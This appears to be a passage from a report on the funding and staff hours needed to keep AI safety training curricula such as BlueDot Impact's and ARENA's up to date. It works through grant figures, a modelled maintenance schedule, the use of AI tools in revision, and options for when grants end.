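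Most of the $25 million came without restrictions, so BlueDot can spend it on a reading list, a website or an office. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists a grant of $25,649,888 over three years for "general support", an average of about $8.5 million a year.

Grant announcements can also go out of date. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact* (2024) lists an earlier award of £3,867,018, or nearly $5 million, over two years. *BlueDot Impact* on Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, lists the same award at $2,468,511 after a change in February 2025. A total based on the original announcements would therefore be about $2.5 million too high.

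BlueDot Impact's job adverts are more informative about maintenance. In 2024, it offered £60,000–90,000 for a specialist to read new AI safety research, decide which papers participants should study, interview experts and redesign the alignment course. A later advert assigned 30% of a specialist's time to placing graduates in jobs, 20% to finding and assessing candidates, and 30% to training design. Training design included running the courses as well as designing them, so curriculum work was at most 30% of the job and probably much less.

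More recently, BlueDot advertised for someone to lead its technical course. An AI-written summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists keeping the technical content current as one of the duties, along with admissions, course strategy, advising participants and training facilitators. Whoever holds the job is responsible for maintenance, but could easily put it off during a busy admissions week.

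ARENA's grants are smaller and pay for a residential programme. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895, and its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records one of £817,200. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, the 2025 grant later rose to £845,790. Assuming it covered three rounds of about 28 people, that is roughly £10,000 per participant, much of which must have gone on travel, housing, food and staff.

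ARENA's seventh round had a programme lead, an operations lead, a head teaching assistant and five other assistants who took turns. The ARENA report on the eighth round names three other assistants. One of them, Nicky Pochinkov, also ran the computing infrastructure, and this work is partly maintenance because exercises on large models depend on it. ARENA also hoped to hire a full-time content developer, whose salary would be the closest thing to a separate maintenance budget. At the salary BlueDot offered in 2024, the post would cost 7–11% of ARENA's 2025 grant, before employer's taxes and pension contributions.

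At Harvard, Barak reimbursed students up to about $50 per group for small projects and $500 for each final project. Reimbursements for the 19 published final projects could have totaled at most about $9,500, and most students spent much less. This money helped students run experiments but did not pay anyone to revise the syllabus.

Staff time was the larger cost. The head teaching assistant reported spending "a lot of time" on the course, without saying how many hours, and expected later rounds to need less as the structure became clearer. The assistant also wrote a long list of suggested final projects, but only about five groups chose one from it. The assistant was unsure whether the list had been worth the effort, but would probably spend about as much time on it in a later round.

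### A worked example in hours

The illustrative 80-item curriculum used earlier to compare revision schedules can also give a rough idea of how many hours maintenance takes. Each item again has a 4% chance per month of needing replacement, and each replacement takes 3 hours. Every revision takes another 40 hours, however many items change. Half of that might go to checking all 80 items for 15 minutes each, and half to the session plans, the changelog and a final test of the website.

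A yearly revision replaces about 30.5 items, so it takes 30.5 × 3 + 40, or about 132 hours.

| Revisions per year | Items replaced per year | Total hours per year | Average share out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.5 | 132 | 21% |
| 2 | 34.1 | 182 | 11% |
| 4 | 36.2 | 269 | 6% |
| 12 | 37.6 | 593 | 2% |

Moving from yearly to quarterly revision takes 137 more hours a year and leaves about 12 fewer items out of date on average. That is less than 12 hours per item. Moving from quarterly to monthly takes another 324 hours and leaves only three fewer items out of date on average, which is more than 100 hours per item. A team whose revisions take this long should usually revise quarterly and make urgent corrections in between.

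To see which assumption matters most, the next table doubles each of them in turn.

| Assumption | Yearly revision | Quarterly revision | Extra hours for quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 132 | 269 | 137 |
| 6 hours per replacement | 223 | 377 | 154 |
| 8% of items out of date per month | 188 | 365 | 177 |
| 80 fixed hours per revision | 172 | 429 | 257 |

The fixed hours matter most for deciding how often to revise, because every revision requires them. If they fell to 20, quarterly revision would take 189 hours a year, only a little more than revising twice a year under the original assumptions. A maintainer who wants to revise more often should first look for ways to shorten the routine checks.

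For a team that revises once a year, the time per replacement has the largest effect on the total. It also varies far more than in the table, since a new reading might take an hour and a new exercise set several weeks. If one item in ten is an exercise set that takes 40 hours to replace, the yearly total rises from 132 hours to 244, and about three exercise sets account for half of the new total. ARENA's total would be higher still, because exercises make up most of its curriculum.

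Assuming about 1,700 working hours a year, the quarterly schedule would take 16% of a full-time job. At BlueDot's 2024 salary range, that is about £9,500 to £14,000 a year, before employer's costs. BlueDot now sets salaries by comparison with San Francisco technology companies, so it would probably pay more. Even so, keeping one reading-based course up to date is cheap compared with teaching hundreds of people, provided the course still has the right aims.

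Rebuilding a course takes more time than maintaining it. If each of BlueDot's expert interviews in 2025 took two hours, including preparation and notes, the interviews alone took over 100 hours, nearly as much as a year's maintenance in the example.

Budgets for open textbooks or other online courses would be a useful comparison only if they separate updating from writing and teaching. Their usefulness also depends on how much of the material changed each year. The cost of correcting a calculus textbook, for example, would be a poor guide for a course that replaces over a third of its items annually. It might still help a team estimate fixed costs, such as hosting, checking links and publishing a new version.

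### What AI tools make cheaper

BlueDot has published the most detailed results, though they are from early 2024. When Jones used language models to write comprehension questions, roughly 20% were good, 50% were vague or irrelevant, and 30% were wrong. To get ten good questions, someone had to read about 50 and know the subject well enough to recognise the wrong ones. Jones still found the models useful because generating more questions cost almost nothing.

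The models were also somewhat useful for planning discussion activities. Around 80% of their ideas were poor, but some of these led staff to better ones. The models did not help much with finding readings or with other exercises, which often depended on what was available online.

These figures are far too pessimistic for current models, which can search the web, read a paper and run its code. If 90% of the questions were good, a maintainer would need to read only about 11 to get ten good ones. Better drafts therefore reduce the work of checking as well as writing. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who has just approved 30 good questions is likely to read the next one less carefully.

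McDougall writes in *How ARENA course material gets made* that he often asked ChatGPT how to improve the structure of his code, and had it write basic helper functions that participants would not have to write themselves. This division of labour was sensible because a faulty helper function will often cause an error when he runs the notebook, whereas a badly chosen exercise can run without errors and still teach the wrong thing.

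Harvard's head teaching assistant used ChatGPT to summarise 21 students' answers to a feedback survey and edited the result very little. The responses to the university's official evaluation were very similar, which is some reassurance about the summary. But a person can read 21 answers in less than an hour, and might notice a problem that only one student raised. ChatGPT would save much more time on BlueDot's thousands of ratings and comments.

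There is less documented evidence on repairing pages, and the Harvard website had a dead link even though Barak used AI tools on it. A simple program can test links every night without a language model. An AI agent becomes useful when it can find a page's new address, confirm that the text is the same and propose the change to a maintainer.

Even an accurate AI tool can leave staff with a lot of work. In a BlueDot pilot, AI systems scored applicants about as accurately as people did, but staff still made every final decision, and the human review took several days. Staff might reasonably accept a similar arrangement for readings, with an agent suggesting options and a specialist choosing among them.

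The example in hours gives a rough idea of how much time AI tools could save. Suppose the 3 hours per replacement are made up of half an hour finding a text, an hour judging it, an hour rewriting the questions and notes, and half an hour testing. If AI tools halve the time for finding and rewriting, each replacement takes 2 hours and 15 minutes, and the quarterly total falls from 269 hours to 241, a saving of only 10%.

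If the tools also halve the 40 fixed hours, by rerunning code and flagging items that newer work may have superseded, the total falls to 161 hours. The team could then revise four times a year with slightly more effort than one manual revision takes. Routine checking is therefore a better first use of AI tools than drafting, at least for a course that is mostly readings. Programming exercises take longer to write, so AI drafting could save much more time there.

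Fast drafting can also increase the workload. A team that adds 20 items because an agent can write them in an afternoon will spend about 27 more hours a year on replacements under the quarterly schedule, plus the time for regular checks. An agent can help with this work too, but somebody still has to decide whether a newcomer needs the extra material. A tool could have summarised BlueDot's interviews in 2025, but staff had to choose who the new courses should serve.

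### What happens when the money ends

Grants usually pay for teaching and maintenance together, so both can stop at the same time. If BlueDot's three-year grant began when it was announced in July 2025, it will end in mid-2028. BlueDot may well have renewed it or found other funders by then. If not, it would need new funding for its whole programme, and it could postpone a quarterly revision more easily than a course that people have already joined.

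BlueDot and ARENA also share a major funder, Coefficient Giving, which ARENA thanks in both of its 2026 reports. A grantmaker there has offered to consider helping universities pay the administrative costs of courses like Harvard's. The shared funding has made it possible to build all this material quickly. But if Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, several curricula could lose their maintainers in the same year, and groups with local copies would have fewer sources of updates.

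Outside groups depend on this money even when they raise their own. In *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, TARA's organisers describe their part-time programme as cost-effective and ask for funding for another cohort. It can be cheap partly because ARENA has already written and tested the exercises. A donation to TARA pays for more people to use those exercises, but not necessarily for anyone to fix them. Even without sending ARENA money, TARA could help maintain them by testing each new release and reporting faults.

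A grant application could budget separately for maintenance, naming the maintainer and the number of hours. It could also reserve enough for a final revision after the last round, in which the maintainer would correct known faults, mark the final version, redirect old links and explain that updates have stopped. This would cost very little compared with a residential programme and would keep the material usable for much longer.

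Charging participants would give BlueDot income that does not depend on one funder. BlueDot considered this in 2024, and Jones reports what applicants and past participants said in interviews. The lowest price they found credible ranged from $10 to $500, and the most they would pay ranged from $85 to $2,000. Past participants said they would have paid much more had they known how valuable the course was. Several promising applicants, particularly students and civil servants, said that cost would keep them out, and BlueDot decided not to charge upfront.

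A fee that covered only maintenance would be small. In the example, under $20 from each of 1,000 participants would fund quarterly revisions at BlueDot's 2024 salaries. But the income would fall if fewer people enrolled, while the reading list would go out of date just as fast. People who study alone or in local groups would also benefit without paying, unless BlueDot restricted access, which would sacrifice much of the value of an open curriculum.

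University salaries are steadier, since a professor's pay doesn't depend on one course. However, the university pays mainly for teaching its own students, and an instructor who moves to another course has little reason to keep the old reading list current for outsiders. The page may stay online for years with the last term's links and deadlines. To avoid this, a department could count the yearly revision as part of someone's teaching load, even in years when the course doesn't run.

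Volunteers can keep working after a grant ends, but they may also stop without notice when they graduate or get busy. They are better suited to corrections and occasional reviews than to testing every exercise each quarter. An organisation that expects to lose its funding should therefore hand only part of the curriculum to volunteers. It could ask them to maintain the ten or so readings that newcomers need most, and mark the rest as no longer updated.
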